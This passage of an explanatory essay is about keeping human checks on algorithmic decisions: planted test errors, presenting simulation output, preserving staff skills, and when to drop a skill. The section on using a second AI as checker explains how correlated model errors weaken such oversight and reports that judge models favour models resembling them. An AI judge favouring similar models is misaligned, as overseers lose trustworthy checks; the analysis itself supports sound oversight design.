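The ranges are wide, but they don't overlap, so the managers would know which situation they were in. With about 100 planted errors in each of two years, they would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 40%. They would learn much less about any one reviewer. If she caught six of ten errors, her true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 90%.

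Planted errors may also keep people alert. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in 2005 that volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. An agency that planted errors in every second file would therefore overestimate how many errors its staff normally catch. Here the 100 planted errors raise the share of wrong files only from 5% to about 6%, which should have little effect on the catch rate.

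An agency that plants errors to test its reviewers has to remove every one before it sends out a decision, or it will wrong someone. Making the errors realistic is harder. If they are all wrong dates and swapped names, reviewers will learn to look for those. Whoever plants the errors has to know how the tool actually fails, and even then will plant only the kinds they have thought of. If Human Services had tested its staff by planting arithmetic errors in Robodebt debts, even an excellent catch rate would not have shown whether averaging was lawful.

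### How experts present the output

Many people who act on an algorithm's answer never use the algorithm themselves and rely on an expert to present the answer. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026) summarises a study of two planning organisations in the western United States, given the pseudonyms Ocean and Mountain. Both used UrbanSim, a program that simulates how a region might develop over 20 years, down to single plots of land. Paul Leonardi and Virginia Leavell based the study on 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation.

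Ocean's planners showed the public as much detail as they could, with 3D graphics, and talked about what "will happen". People became absorbed in the simulation, took it for the future and no longer saw why they needed planners. Mountain's planners used ordinary charts, left out much of the detail and discussed what people wanted separately from the modelling. Their audiences continued to treat the simulation as one of several possibilities, and the planners kept their authority.

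Mountain's approach costs little and fits what we know about forecasts, since nobody can predict what will stand on a given plot in 20 years. But the study compares only two organisations, and it measures the planners' standing, not whether Mountain made better plans or caught more errors. Planners also have an interest in being needed. Mountain limited the public's part in the modelling, and if it had hidden a mistake about somebody's street, residents would have had less chance of noticing. In Robodebt and the Deloitte affair, outsiders who could see the details found many of the errors. It would be better to publish the detail with a plain statement of how uncertain it is.

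### Staff policy in financial institutions

*Banking AI Gains Without Hollowing Workforce Capabilities*, by five public policy students at the London School of Economics, examines how institutions such as central banks can use AI without losing their skills. The students discussed some of their ideas with a small group of Bank of England staff, but based their argument on earlier research. They observe that many public bodies teach staff to use AI safely, but few seem to monitor whether existing skills are fading.

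Under one proposal, rules for using AI would differ by career stage. Junior analysts would still write first drafts and clean up messy data themselves, because that is how they learn to judge such work. Senior staff would practise analysing problems independently. The institution would keep a running record of which tasks it has handed to AI and which skills are therefore at risk, and staff would sometimes compare their own work with an AI-assisted version.

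This fits the experiments with beginners, who tended to learn least when the AI did the work for them. It also means the institution gives up the largest immediate gains, because AI often speeds up junior staff the most. A manager with a deadline will be tempted to keep making exceptions unless someone senior has agreed to accept slower work from trainees.

The students also propose that teams audit their skills together, since individuals often don't notice what they have lost. Colleagues may well spot gaps that one person would miss, but a team can also be wrong in the same way. AccComp's accountants had a key user and regular training sessions, and they would probably have rated their own skills highly in 2014. They would have learned more from doing a few cases without the software than from a meeting.

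### Using another AI as the checker

All of these measures take up people's time, and a second AI could do much of the checking instead. It can read every file, and unlike staff, it doesn't lose concentration after half an hour or get worse from lack of practice. If the first AI is already more accurate than the staff, a second one may also be better than they are at finding the first one's mistakes. Accuracy ratings from other models have already helped doctors using an AI's advice.

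Whether this works depends on how often the two systems make the same mistakes. Suppose each system gets 500 of 10,000 cases wrong, staff look only at cases where the answers differ, and the systems give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases they both get wrong.

| | Errors independent | Half of errors on the same cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 25 | 250 |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 15 | 150 |
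| Answers differ, so staff look | 960 | 600 |

The comparison misses 15 of the first AI's 500 mistakes if the two systems' errors are independent, and 150 if they overlap. Even with overlapping errors, the comparison is still useful. If staff settled every disagreement correctly, 150 errors would remain, fewer than the 200 that the strong reviewers left, and staff would read 600 files instead of 10,000. But the two systems disagree less often when their errors overlap, and a manager could easily take that as a sign that both had become more reliable.

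The 60% figure comes from a real measurement in a different setting. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models picking at random from the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models get better, and that a model used as a judge gives higher marks to models that resemble it. Buying the checker from another supplier therefore gives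 less protection than one might expect, as did spreading money over a hundred mortgage pools before 2008.

A second check is more likely to catch an algorithm's mistake if it uses different evidence. Another language model might have accepted the invented books in Deloitte's report as plausible, but a library catalogue would have had no entry for them. A second AI would not have caught Robodebt's errors if it had used the same averaged incomes, but it could have if it had compared them with recipients' payslips. People still have to choose the evidence and settle disagreements between the systems, which will often be the hardest cases. An agency that relies on a second AI can manage with fewer human experts, but they have to be good enough to decide those cases.

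### When to let a skill go

Institutions can't keep every skill, and they shouldn't try. Hardly anyone in an accounts office can use a slide rule or a table of logarithms, and clients are no worse off. Hospital laboratories no longer count most blood cells by eye, but staff don't need to be able to do the machine's work to see that it has gone wrong. They regularly run samples with known values through it to check whether it has drifted, and if it breaks down they can use another machine.

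A skill is harder to give up when people also use it for something else. An officer who works out a benefit by hand also learns what to ask a claimant and how to explain a refusal, which may matter more than the arithmetic. A backup is less useful if it could fail along with the tool. The US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015, years after dropping them, partly because an enemy might jam or hack satellite navigation for every ship at once.

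If the only worry is that the tool might stop working, a rough calculation can help decide whether to keep the skill. Practice is worth it if its yearly cost is less than the annual chance of losing the tool multiplied by the extra damage if nobody can do the work. Suppose practice costs a firm €20,000 a year and it has a 5% chance each year of losing its software. If being unprepared would cost an extra €300,000, the expected loss is €15,000 a year, and the firm can reasonably stop practising. If it would cost an extra €500,000, the expected loss is €25,000 a year, and the firm should keep practising.

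The firm also needs time to relearn the work. AccComp's accountants took well over a year, even with consultants, old records and clients who were willing to wait. A hospital whose diagnostic system fails overnight would not have that long, because it has patients to diagnose the next morning.

A benefits agency deciding whether to keep staff who can work out what claimants are owed would usually get the wrong answer if it counted only its own budget. When it wrongly stops someone's payments, the claimant bears the rent arrears, and if she never appeals, the mistake may even look like a saving. The agency should count her losses too, and they will often be large enough to justify keeping those staff.
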